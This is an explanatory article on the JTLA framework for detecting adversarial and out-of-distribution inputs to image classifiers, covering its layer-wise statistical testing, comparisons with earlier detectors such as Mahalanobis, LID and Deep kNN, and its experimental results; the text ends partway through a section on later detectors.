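# JTLA, a framework by Somesh Jha and colleagues for detecting anomalous inputs to neural network classifiers

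## What are anomalous inputs, and how did earlier detectors look for them?

JTLA (Joint statistical Testing across DNN Layers for Anomalies) flags inputs on which an image classifier's answer should not be trusted. A DNN, or deep neural network, is the type of program that does the classifying. JTLA works alongside an already trained network without changing it. It compares the numbers that the network computes internally for an input with those that normal inputs produce, and turns the differences into a single anomaly score.

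Four computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed JTLA: Jayaram Raghuram, Varun Chandrasekaran, Somesh Jha and Suman Banerjee. Raghuram and Chandrasekaran contributed equally, and Raghuram is the corresponding author. The method first appeared in a July 2020 draft, *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020), under the name ReBeL, short for "Reading Between the Layers". A year later they presented a reworked paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021), which renamed the method JTLA and recast it as a general framework with interchangeable parts. Its abstract covers only detection, whereas the draft's also described assigning a corrected class to inputs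 flagged as adversarial.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Much of this research relies on the CIFAR-10 collection, whose colour images are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The first layer of the network computes a new list from these numbers, and each later layer computes another from the previous layer's list. The list that a layer outputs is the input's layer representation at that layer. In the 34-layer network that Raghuram and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the length of this list rises to 65,536 numbers near the start and falls to 512 shortly before the end.

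Layers also differ in what they represent. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes how a network for recognising objects typically detects shapes and colours in its early layers and combines them into parts of objects in later ones. The last layer holds one score for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For class c with score z_c, it divides e^(z_c) by the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores. The classifier chooses the class with the largest result.

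A softmax classifier cannot answer "none of these". A network trained on ten classes, among them dogs, trucks and horses, will assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten. The softmax value for the chosen class is often high even then, so a simple cut-off on that value is not enough to detect such inputs. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, start from the observation that networks give confident, wrong answers on unfamiliar images. Papernot and McDaniel point to manipulated images on which the softmax value for the wrong class is higher than the value for the right class was before the manipulation.

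A detector adds the option of refusing to classify an input, which a classifier otherwise lacks. The right response to a flagged input depends on the application. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) give two examples. A self-driving car could slow down, pull over and wait for instructions, and a clinic could take a new scan before anyone attempts a diagnosis.

### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

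In the JTLA paper, anomalous inputs are of two kinds. The first, an adversarial input, is a normal input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the classifier assign x + δ to any wrong class, or to a particular one the attacker has chosen. For example, the classifier may label an altered image of the digit 1 as a 7, although any person would still read it as a 1.

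An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source or class that the training data did not cover. Examples are the house number and a photograph of an animal that belongs to none of the ten classes. Such inputs can occur in ordinary use, without an attacker.

Detectors usually test whether an input is improbable among all the data. This works well enough for OOD inputs, but it can miss an adversarial input, which lies very close to an ordinary image. Raghuram and colleagues therefore test how typical an input is of each class. They hypothesize that an adversarial image looks typical of its true class and atypical of the class the network predicts. For example, a 1 altered so that the network classifies it as a 7 still resembles other 1s but is unusual among 7s.

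Miller and colleagues had built a detector on much the same idea. They expected an attacked image to be "too atypical" of the predicted class and "too typical" of some other class, and they combined both signs in one number. The defender does not need to know the image's true (source) class and can instead use the best-fitting class other than the predicted one. Only the first sign applies to an OOD input, which should look atypical of the predicted class but has no source class to resemble.

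### Terms for building and judging a detector

Several of these detectors, including JTLA, use k-nearest neighbours (kNN). An input's nearest neighbours are the k stored examples whose representations are closest to its own, where the designer chooses k. If most of an image's neighbours at some layer are cats but the network classifies the image as a truck, the mismatch suggests that the input is anomalous.

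A test statistic measures how far an input's representation at one layer is from those of normal inputs of a given class. Its p-value is the probability that a normal input would give a test statistic at least as extreme. If 20 out of 1,000 normal images have a test statistic at least as large as that of the image being tested, the estimated p-value is 0.02. This does not mean that the image has a 2% chance of being normal.

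A detector that outputs a score flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags at that threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs, so researchers prefer measures that cover many thresholds, and the JTLA paper uses two.

Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. Average precision depends on how common anomalies are in the test set, so it means little without that proportion. For example, a detector might catch 90% of anomalies and wrongly flag 5% of normal inputs. With 1,000 anomalies and 1,000 normal inputs, 900 of its 950 flags are right, a precision of about 95%.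 With 10 anomalies and 1,000 normal inputs, 9 of its 59 flags are right, a precision of about 15%.

The other measure, pAUC (partial area under the curve), is the area under the ROC curve at low false positive rates, for instance below 0.2. The ROC curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false positive rate. pAUC leaves out higher rates because hardly anyone would use a detector that raised so many false alarms. Apart from sampling noise, pAUC does not depend on the share of anomalies in the test set.

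### Five earlier detectors

Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with five methods from 2018 and 2019. Two are supervised, meaning they train or tune on known anomalies, and the other three are unsupervised.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It models the representations of each class at a given layer as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each class has its own centre, and all classes share one covariance matrix, which describes the distribution's shape. For a new input, the detector computes the distance to every centre, scaled by that shape, and keeps the smallest. It repeats this at each layer and takes a weighted sum of the results. The weights are fitted to examples of normal and anomalous inputs using logistic regression, a standard method for telling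 two groups apart. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, the basic score from the final features detected 54.5% of house-number images, and the combined score detected 91.5%. Shifting each input slightly in the direction that makes it look more normal before measuring raised this to 96.4%.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) detects adversarial images using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, so faster accumulation indicates more dimensions. If r_i is the distance to the i-th of k nearest neighbours, the estimate is minus the inverse of the average of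 log(r_i / r_k). Normal images occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. An attack can change an image in any direction, so it tends to move the image off that part, which raises the estimate. In a two-dimensional illustration from the paper, the estimate is about 4.36 for an adversarial point and 1.53 for a normal one, although ordinary density measures cannot distinguish them. The detector computes the estimate at each layer and passes the results to a classifier trained on adversarial, normal and randomly noisy images. Ma and colleagues presented it as a proof of concept. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made with a different network.

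Odds, the detector introduced in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), uses only the class scores at the output, not the inner layers. It adds random noise to the input many times and records how the gap between the predicted class and each other class shifts. On a normal image the gap should stay roughly stable. An adversarial change tends to work only on the exact image it was made for, so noise partly undoes it and the scores move back towards the true class. The detector standardises the average shift for each pair of classes and flags the input if any pair exceeds its threshold. The test itself needs no examples of attacks. Against a standard attack on CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues reported a 99% detection rate with fewer than 1% false positives.

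Papernot and McDaniel's Deep kNN finds an input's nearest training examples at every layer. For each candidate class, it counts the neighbours with a different label and adds these counts over all layers. The class's p-value is the fraction of a separate set of normal examples whose total is at least as high. Deep kNN predicts the class with the highest p-value. If even that p-value is low, the training data offer little support for any class. On distorted images and images from unknown classes, the highest p-value averaged below 10%, while an ordinary network's softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%.

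*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) defines the Trust Score as the distance from an input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. An optional first step discards outlying training examples. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. The user can measure the distances on the raw pixels or at one of the network's layers. Jiang and colleagues found that this choice matters and that the score works less well in high-dimensional spaces. They aimed to catch mistaken predictions in general rather than attacks specifically.

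| Detector | What it measures | Layers | How it combines them | Needs known anomalies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class centre | Several, early to late | Weighted sum with learned weights | Yes |
| LID | How fast neighbours accumulate with distance | All intermediate layers | Weighted sum with learned weights | Yes |
| Odds | Shift of the class scores under noise | Output scores only | Nothing to combine | No |
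| Deep kNN | Neighbours whose label differs from the candidate class | All | Adds the counts, then takes a p-value | No |
| Trust Score | Distance to another class relative to the predicted class | One, of the user's choice | Nothing to combine | No |

The comparison does not include a sixth method, the Gram-matrix detector of Sastry and Oore. This detector checks whether the correlations between features at each layer fall within the range found in training images of the predicted class, and adds up the amounts by which they fall outside it.

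### What the JTLA authors found lacking

Raghuram and colleagues objected most visibly to the reliance on known anomalies. A detector that learns from one attack may miss another, or the same attack at a different strength, and a defender rarely knows in advance which attacks to expect. (Most detectors of the time had also failed against attackers who knew about them.) The objection is sound in principle, but Lee and colleagues' results with a supervised detector partly answered it. They reported that their Mahalanobis detector, when tuned on one simple attack, also caught more complex ones, and that it performed nearly as well when tuned on normal data alone.

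Another criticism is that some detectors, such as Odds and the Trust Score, use only one layer, so they can't detect an anomaly that appears only in another. The jump from 54.5% to 91.5% in the Mahalanobis results suggests that relying on one layer can make detection much worse, at least for OOD images.

Other detectors use density models, which try to model the distribution of normal representations. This is hard when the representations have tens of thousands of dimensions. The Gaussians in the Mahalanobis detector fit intermediate layers especially poorly, because values there are often non-negative and one class may form several clusters. Miller and colleagues addressed part of this problem by choosing densities suited to non-negative values, but the high number of dimensions was still a difficulty.

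Neither LID nor the Mahalanobis detector takes the network's predicted class into account. LID does not use classes, and the Mahalanobis detector measures the distance at each layer to the nearest class, whichever class the network predicted. Suppose the network classifies an adversarial image of a dog as a truck, but at an early layer the image is still close to the dogs. The distance there is small, so the image passes as normal, even though its closeness to the dogs conflicts with the prediction and should have marked it as anomalous. Raghuram and colleagues report that conditioning on the predicted class improved detection.

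Deep kNN avoids nearly all of these criticisms, since it needs no known anomalies, covers every layer, fits no density and can test the predicted class directly. The remaining criticism, which Raghuram and colleagues put first in 2021, is that there is no agreed, principled way to build a detector. One method adds raw neighbour counts, another learns weights for distances, and a third takes the largest of several standardised shifts. Few of these methods put their layer scores on a common scale before combining them, even though a distance of 50 may be ordinary at one layer and extreme at the next. These differences make it hard to tell whether one detector beats another because of what it measures or because of how it combines its scores.

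## How does JTLA decide that an input is anomalous?

JTLA divides detection into four steps. It computes test statistics at each layer, normalises them to a common scale, aggregates them into a score and compares the score with a threshold. Raghuram and colleagues call this a meta-algorithm because a designer can change the method used in one step and keep the others. For example, a designer can use another detector's layer measurements in the first step and see whether detection improves or worsens.

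Before running the detector, the defender passes a set of normal, labelled images through the network and stores each image's layer representations, true class and predicted class. These reference images define what counts as normal. They should not come from the network's training data, because the network fits those images more closely than new ones, so a normal new image could look anomalous by comparison.

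### Comparing an input with each class

For a classifier with m classes, JTLA computes m + 1 test statistics at each layer. One compares the input with reference images for which the network predicted the same class. The other m compare it with reference images from each true class, one class per statistic. JTLA tests every class because the true class of a new input is unknown.

If the network predicts "dog", two of these statistics concern dogs. One uses reference images that the network predicted to be dogs, and the other uses reference images that actually show dogs. The first group includes some cats that the network mistook for dogs and leaves out the dogs it failed to recognise. The two groups are nearly the same for the CIFAR-10 network, which classifies 95.45% of test images correctly. They differ more for the network trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, which classifies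 89.42% correctly.

The detector in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) can test an input against images whose true class is the one the network predicted. A normal image that the network misclassifies is then compared with images of the wrong class and may look anomalous. For a test meant to have a 1% false positive rate, and a network as accurate as the SVHN one, the paper's formula guarantees only that the rate stays below about 11.5%. JTLA's predicted-class statistic avoids this problem because its comparison group includes normal images that the network misclassified as that class.

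The statistic in JTLA's main experiments uses the class labels of nearest neighbours. At each layer, the detector finds the k reference images closest to the input by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and not on their lengths. It then counts the neighbours from each class. If k_i neighbours belong to class i, and π_i is the share expected from that class for normal inputs, the statistic is

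T = Σ k_i log(k_i / (k π_i)),

where the sum runs over all classes and a class with no neighbours adds nothing. T is zero when the observed shares equal the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge. Each layer has its own expected shares for each of the m + 1 comparisons, which the designer estimates from the neighbours of the reference images. Raghuram and colleagues add a small count for every class when they do this. Otherwise an expected share could be zero, and a single neighbour from that class would make T infinite.

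An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier knows only cats, dogs and ships, k is 10, and the network predicts "dog" for some image. At one layer, the expected shares of cats, dogs and ships are 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 for images predicted as dogs, and 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for true cats. The image's neighbours are seven cats and three dogs. The two statistics are

T(dog) = 7 ln(7/1.5) + 3 ln(3/8) = 7.84

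T(cat) = 7 ln(7/8) + 3 ln(3/1.5) = 1.14.

The neighbours fit a cat far better than a dog, although the network's answer was "dog".

T measures departure from the expected shares in any direction. An image whose ten neighbours are all dogs gets T = 2.23 for dog, whereas one with nine dogs and a cat gets 0.65. The raw value therefore does not measure how doglike an image is, and 2.23 may be quite common among normal dogs. Statistical theory gives an approximate distribution for T when k is large, but Raghuram and colleagues use a small k, so they instead look at how often each value occurs in the reference images.

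### From statistics to p-values

In the normalisation step, JTLA estimates a p-value for each T from the reference images in that comparison group. This puts all the layers on the same scale.

The number of reference images limits the precision of each p-value. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the detector had 8,000 reference images at a time, or about 800 per class, so one image changes a p-value by a little over 0.001. To reduce the noise, Raghuram and colleagues average each p-value over a hundred bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random, with replacement, from the reference images.

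The Fisher variant of JTLA also computes a p-value for each pair of layers, which is the share of reference images that reach or exceed the input's T at both layers. This can detect combinations that are rare even though each value is fairly common. If 10% of normal images reach the first value and 10% reach the second, but only 1% reach both, the pair's p-value is 0.01 while each layer's is 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the detector uses eight representations, counting the input itself, which form 28 pairs. It therefore computes 36 p-values for each comparison, or 396 per image across the eleven comparisons. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so Raghuram and colleagues recommend using pairs only when the detector uses few layers. They were concerned about computing time and about false positives from testing so many p-values.

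The other variant uses aK-LPE (averaged localised p-value estimation), which treats an image's statistics from all the layers as a single point, in eight dimensions for CIFAR-10. The p-value of a point t is the probability that a normal point x falls somewhere at least as sparsely populated, meaning that f0(x) ≤ f0(t), where f0 is the density of normal points. Qian, Root and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs*, explain the reason for this definition. Accepting every point whose p-value is at least α gives the smallest region that still contains a share 1 − α of normal points, and a smaller region leaves fewer places where an anomaly would be accepted as normal.

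Because f0 is unknown, JTLA uses distances instead. A point in a sparse region lies far from its neighbours. JTLA averages the distances to the neighbours ranked from about k/2 to 3k/2, and the p-value is the share of reference points with an average at least as large. Qian and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour estimates of this kind converge on the true p-value as the reference set grows. The estimates can be unreliable when the set is limited, and Raghuram and colleagues warn that the method needs many normal examples. Estimating the p-value is still much easier than modelling the density of the representations.

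Because aK-LPE responds to sparseness, it can flag combinations that the Fisher variant would miss, such as an unusually low T at every layer. The Fisher variant counts a low T only as a sign that the input is normal.

### Combining the layers

The aK-LPE variant has one p-value for each comparison, so it needs no further aggregation. The Fisher variant has many and multiplies them together. Suppose the detector in the invented example uses two layers and no layer pair. The p-values for dog are 0.40 and 0.01, with a product of 0.004. Those for cat are 0.50 and 0.30, with a product of 0.15. The p-values for ship are lower.

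The name "Fisher" is a little misleading here, because JTLA uses the plain product of the p-values. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, converts that product into a combined p-value by computing −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values and looking the result up in a chi-squared distribution. The conversion is necessary because a product of p-values is not itself a p-value. If two tests are independent, the product of their p-values is 0.004 or less in about 2.6% of normal cases, so the proper combined p-value for dog is 0.026.

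Fisher's method also assumes that the tests are independent, but the tests on a network's layers are not, since each layer computes its output from the one before. Suppose eight layers carried the same information and each gave a p-value of 0.05. The product of the p-values would be about 0.00000000004, although the eight layers provide no more evidence than one. The layer pairs add to the dependence because they reuse the same statistics.

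JTLA can tolerate both departures because it sets its threshold from the scores of normal images. Those images pass through the same dependent layers, so their scores are exaggerated in the same way. The false positive rate is therefore close to the intended rate, even though the product can't be interpreted exactly as a probability. Detection may still suffer, because layers that largely repeat each other are counted separately and can together outweigh one layer that shows something different.

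Raghuram and colleagues also tried combining the p-values using the harmonic mean p-value, which is less sensitive to dependence between them. It averages 1/q over all the p-values q, with optional weights, and inverts the result. A single very small p-value dominates this average. They found that this method performed comparably to the product or slightly worse, which surprised them because Fisher's method assumes the p-values are independent.

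*p-DkNN* (2022) introduced a related detector that averages the p-values and doubles the result, because strong dependence between layers is expected. This rule is valid under any dependence, but it loses the signal completely in the invented example.

| Rule | Combined value for dog | Combined value for cat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product, as in JTLA | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| Fisher's method with the conversion, assuming independence | 0.026 | 0.43 |
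| Harmonic mean, equal weights | 0.020 | 0.375 |
| Average, doubled | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Haroush and colleagues keep Fisher's statistic as an option but calibrate the final result on held-out normal images, which gives a valid p-value without assuming that the layers are independent. They also add 1 to the counts behind each p-value so that none can be zero, because a single zero would make the product of the p-values zero regardless of the other layers.

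Later work on OOD detection continued to use Fisher's method. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) offers it alongside a rule based on the Cauchy distribution. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses it to merge the p-values of several detectors, which raised the average area under the ROC curve by 1.4% over the best previous method. Fisher's method evidently can work well in practice despite its assumption that the p-values are independent.

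### One score for attacks and another for unfamiliar images

The adversarial score compares the predicted class with its strongest rival:

adversarial score = ln(largest combined value among the other classes / combined value for the predicted class).

In the example this is ln(0.15/0.004) = 3.62. An OOD input has no source class to resemble, so the OOD score leaves out the rival:

OOD score = ln(1 / combined value for the predicted class).

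For the same image it is ln(1/0.004) = 5.52.

Now take a normal dog image that the network classifies correctly. Its neighbours at one layer are nine dogs and a cat, so T is 0.65 for dog and 14.05 for cat. Suppose the p-values at the two layers are 0.60 and 0.50 for dog, and 0.02 and 0.01 for cat, again with lower values for ship. The products are 0.30 for dog and 0.0002 for cat, and the adversarial score is −7.31.

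The table adds two more invented cases, in which the network misclassifies a normal image of a cat and an image of a house number as dogs.

| Image, predicted "dog" | Combined value for dog | Best combined value for another class | Adversarial score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog | 0.30 | 0.0002 | −7.31 | 1.20 |
| Normal cat, misclassified | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Adversarial cat | 0.004 | 0.15 | 3.62 | 5.52 |
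| House number | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.41 | 6.91 |

The adversarial score hardly separates the house number from the misclassified cat, because the house number is a poor match for every class. The OOD score separates them easily. It is also high for the adversarial image, but it doesn't use the evidence that the image resembles a cat. A defender has to choose one score in advance or run both, which may raise more false alarms.

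Leaving out Fisher's conversion does not affect which images have the highest OOD scores, because the conversion never changes the order of two products. It can change how images rank by adversarial score, because that score is a ratio of two products. With the conversion, the adversarial cat's score would be 2.81 instead of 3.62, and other images' scores would shift by different amounts.

### Setting the threshold

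The defender chooses an acceptable false positive rate, computes the scores of normal images, and sets the threshold to flag that fraction of them. With 1,000 normal images and a target of 1%, a threshold equal to the tenth-highest score flags ten images. This requires no examples of attacks or OOD images. The false positive rate will hold in use only as long as normal inputs resemble the images used to set the threshold.

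The paper's formula for the threshold contains a slip. It defines the threshold as the supremum, or upper limit, of all values that keep the false positive rate at or below the target. Raising the threshold never adds false positives, so every higher value also qualifies. The formula therefore gives an infinite threshold, and the detector would never flag anything. The sensible reading is the lowest value that meets the target, since this catches the most anomalies. The slip does not affect average precision or pAUC, which do not depend on any single threshold.

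### Choices in practice

Raghuram and colleagues took their reference images from each dataset's test set, which the network had not seen in training. They split each test set into five parts, used four to build the detector and the fifth to measure its performance, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

Jha and colleagues set k to n^0.4, rounded up, where n is the number of reference images. For 8,000 images this gives k = 37. They used the same rule for the other detectors that need a k, after finding that it did about as well as a range of other values.

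Finding neighbours among lists of tens of thousands of numbers is slow, and distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. JTLA therefore first shortens most of the lists with a linear projection designed to keep neighbouring points close together. To choose the new length, Raghuram and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the data actually occupy at each layer. They then tried 20 lengths between that estimate and ten times it, and kept the one at which a simple nearest-neighbour classifier made the fewest errors. In the CIFAR-10 network, the projection shortened the list from the first block of layers from 65,536 numbers to 580, and the list from the fourth block from 8,192 to 15. The ten class scores at the output needed no reduction. The detector will miss an anomaly that shows up only in the directions the projection discards.

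Even with shorter lists, comparing each input with every reference image takes time, so the detector uses NNDescent, an algorithm that finds most of the true nearest neighbours without checking every candidate.

A designer can also replace the class-count statistic with any other statistic that is larger for less typical inputs. The simplest alternative is the share of neighbours outside the class, which is 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat in the invented example. Deep kNN uses a similar count, but JTLA computes a p-value at each layer before combining the layers. Raghuram and colleagues also adapted the Trust Score, inverted so that larger values mean a less typical input, and local intrinsic dimensionality measured within one class. They note that Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix deviations could also be used.

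JTLA can use several statistics per layer. Using three would give 24 numbers for the CIFAR-10 network instead of eight, and the later steps would work as before. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that this might also make the detector harder to evade, since an attacker would have to keep all the statistics normal at once.

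## How well did JTLA detect anomalies, and how does it compare with other detectors?

Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on three classifiers, each with ten classes. One recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and classifies 99.12% of test images correctly. The others are the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks described earlier. The researchers used the same five-fold rotation of the test set for every detector.

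Jha and colleagues made the adversarial images with three standard attacks, none of which takes the detector into account. All three use the network's gradients, which show how its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, changing every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, 40 in these tests, and after each one pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a fixed limit, ε, from its original value. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest overall change that gives a wrong class the highest score. Its "confidence" setting controls how far ahead that class must be.

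For the main comparison, Raghuram and colleagues chose the attack settings that change the image least, because small changes are harder to detect. They set the CW confidence to zero and ε to 1/255, which let PGD change each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255.

### Standard attacks

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both variants of JTLA had higher average precision than the other detectors in most comparisons. Mahalanobis, Odds and Deep kNN each did well in some tests and badly in others, and LID did badly in nearly all of them. JTLA usually outperformed Mahalanobis and LID even though they had the advantage of being trained on images from the same attack they were tested on, while JTLA was trained without any attack images.

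The MNIST results were closer. Odds and the Trust Score matched or slightly beat JTLA against FGSM and CW, measured by pAUC at false positive rates below 0.2. Odds also beat it against PGD, although every detector except LID and Deep kNN scored above 0.95 there. Odds uses only the class scores, and the Trust Score did well on MNIST using the layer just before them. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that attacks on MNIST leave distinctive traces in these last layers. If so, the earlier layers would add little. Neither detector did as well across the other datasets.

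The paper graphs most of these results, but its tables give some exact figures for the Fisher variant. The variant's average precision against CW was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.963 on SVHN. Against PGD, it fell to 0.771 and 0.738. A difference in the share of adversarial images between the test sets could explain part of that gap, but not the fall in pAUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.938 to 0.779. The weakest PGD images were therefore harder to detect.

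For the CW and FGSM graphs, Raghuram and colleagues sorted the adversarial images by the size of the change and added them to the test set in stages, smallest changes first, until they made up as much as 30% of it. The proportion of adversarial images and the size of the changes therefore increase together along the horizontal axis. A higher proportion raises average precision by itself, so a rising curve does not prove that larger changes are easier to detect. Comparing two detectors at the same point is still fair, because both scored the same images.

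### Training on one attack and testing on another

Raghuram and colleagues also trained the supervised detectors on one attack and tested all the detectors on another. They varied the strength of both attacks, choosing ε at random between 1/255 and 9/255 for PGD and the confidence between 0 and 22 for CW.

| Dataset | Trained on CW, tested on PGD | Trained on PGD, tested on CW |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis and both JTLA variants best | Odds best, then both JTLA variants |
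| SVHN | Both JTLA variants best | Both JTLA variants best, then Odds |
| MNIST | aK-LPE variant and Trust Score best | JTLA, Odds and Trust Score about equal |

Only Mahalanobis and LID train on attacks, so testing on a different attack could affect only them. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis coped when trained on CW and tested on PGD, but did poorly in the reverse case. This gives some support to the objection that supervised detectors miss unfamiliar attacks. LID did poorly throughout, including when the training and test attacks matched, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of changing attacks.

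Odds does not train on attacks, so its success on CIFAR-10 must have another cause. Raghuram and colleagues point out that CW works by shifting the gap between the scores of two classes, which is the quantity Odds measures. JTLA did better than Odds on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison, where CW was at its weakest setting, so JTLA's lead on that dataset seems to depend on the strength of the attack.

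### Unfamiliar images

For the OOD tests, Raghuram and colleagues paired MNIST with Not-MNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. They paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN house numbers and with classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs in 100 classes. They left out LID and Odds, which were designed for adversarial images.

JTLA did better than Deep kNN and the Trust Score but worse than Mahalanobis, which was almost perfect in the 2020 draft's two out-of-distribution tests. Mahalanobis was trained on outliers, which in the draft came from the same experiment's training folds. Raghuram and colleagues argue that a defender would rarely have such examples.

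Results from Haroush and colleagues indicate how much tuning on outliers can improve detection. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, Mahalanobis detected 96.4% of outliers at a 5% false positive rate when its designers tuned it on outliers. With the same kind of network, it detected 75.8% when tuned on adversarial images instead. The advantage varied with the data, however. Even without outliers for tuning, Mahalanobis detected 95.5% of images from TinyImageNet and 98.1% from LSUN, two other photograph collections.

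Haroush and colleagues blame JTLA's weaker OOD results on its use of nearest neighbours among very long representations, although JTLA shortens most of these first. The criticism may be partly right, but the Mahalanobis detector was trained on outliers, which is at least as plausible an explanation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the detectors without training either on outliers.

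### Which parts of JTLA mattered

Raghuram and colleagues changed or removed parts of JTLA to see how much each contributed. The table gives the average precision of several versions in two of their four tests.

| Version of JTLA | SVHN, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, all layers with layer pairs | 0.7382 | 0.9664 |
| Fisher, all layers without pairs | 0.7393 | 0.9667 |
| aK-LPE, all layers | 0.7161 | 0.9650 |
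| Fisher, last three layers with pairs | 0.6847 | 0.9660 |
| Fisher, final layer only | 0.6347 | 0.9664 |
| Fisher, all layers with pairs, using the OOD score | 0.7078 | 0.9620 |

Using many layers instead of only the final one raised average precision in three of the four tests, by about 0.10 on SVHN under PGD, 0.05 on SVHN under CW and 0.03 on CIFAR-10 under PGD. It made no difference on CIFAR-10 under CW. Raghuram and colleagues attribute this to the design of CW, which works on the class scores, so the evidence is already in the final layer.

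Testing the layers jointly did not help, even though JTLA is named for joint testing. Testing pairs of layers changed the results by only a few thousandths, and aK-LPE, which considers all the layers at once, did worse than Fisher's product in all four tests. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that 500 to 5,000 examples per class were too few for aK-LPE. Alternatively, unusual combinations of layers may add little to what each layer shows separately. The MNIST test on unfamiliar PGD attacks is a partial exception, because the aK-LPE variant was among the best detectors and the Fisher variant was not.

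The adversarial score beat the OOD score in every test on attacks, by 0.03 on SVHN under PGD. This supports the hypothesis that an adversarial image still resembles its true class, because only the adversarial score uses that resemblance. The gain was modest, though, and most of the detection came from how poorly the image matched the predicted class.

These experiments did not include a version of JTLA that combined raw test statistics instead of p-values. They therefore can't show how much JTLA gained from putting the layers on a common scale, which is one of its main differences from Deep kNN.

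### Running time

JTLA was also fairly fast. These are the average times per fold, in minutes, on a server with four graphics processors and 32 processor cores.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Score | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| JTLA, aK-LPE variant | 2.18 | 5.01 |
| JTLA, Fisher variant | 2.73 | 6.37 |
| Deep kNN | 11.99 | 23.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 15.08 | 4.19 |
| LID | 49.74 | 100.80 |
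| Odds | 142.94 | 33.60 |

Odds is slow on CIFAR-10 because it runs many noisy copies of each new image through a large network. Mahalanobis spends much of its time searching for the best noise setting, which a defender would do only once. The figures therefore don't show how long each detector would take to check one image. Leaving out the layer pairs should make the Fisher variant faster, and the ablations suggest that this would barely reduce detection performance.

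### Correcting the label

The system in the 2020 draft also tried to recover the right class for flagged images. If an image's adversarial score was below the threshold, the system kept the network's answer. Otherwise, it chose the class whose reference images gave the highest combined p-value. In the invented example of the cat that the network classified as a dog, this rule would change the answer to "cat".

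Raghuram and colleagues compared the rule with Deep kNN's method of choosing a class. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with CW, with a target false positive rate of 2%, their rule gave the right class for 52.67% of images and Deep kNN for 19.54%. On SVHN the figures were 63.26% and 1.25%, and on MNIST 88.86% and 4.54%. Without a defence, accuracy would have been close to zero. The rule did little harm to accuracy on unaltered images, which was 94.93% for CIFAR-10.

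Stronger attacks reduced the benefit. Raising the CW confidence to 6 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 26.51%. Errors can occur because the detector doesn't flag an image or because the rule chooses the wrong class. A stricter false positive target of 0.5% lowered Deep kNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 19.54% to 1.78%, so it probably made many of its errors by failing to flag images.

The ICML paper leaves out label correction. Even at its best on CIFAR-10, the rule gave the wrong label for nearly half of the attacked images, so refusing to classify flagged images would be safer in most applications. Label correction also does not help with OOD images, which may not belong to any of the network's classes.

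### Later detectors that combine layers

Several later detectors also use evidence from across the network. The three discussed here were not tested against JTLA, so their results can't be used to rank it, but they are relevant to its design.

Haroush and colleagues presented a detector called MaSF at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. A layer's output is made up of separate grids of numbers called channels. MaSF takes the largest value in each channel and converts it to a p-value. It combines the p-values within each layer using Simes' rule, which is sensitive to a few very small values, and then combines the results across layers using Fisher's statistic.

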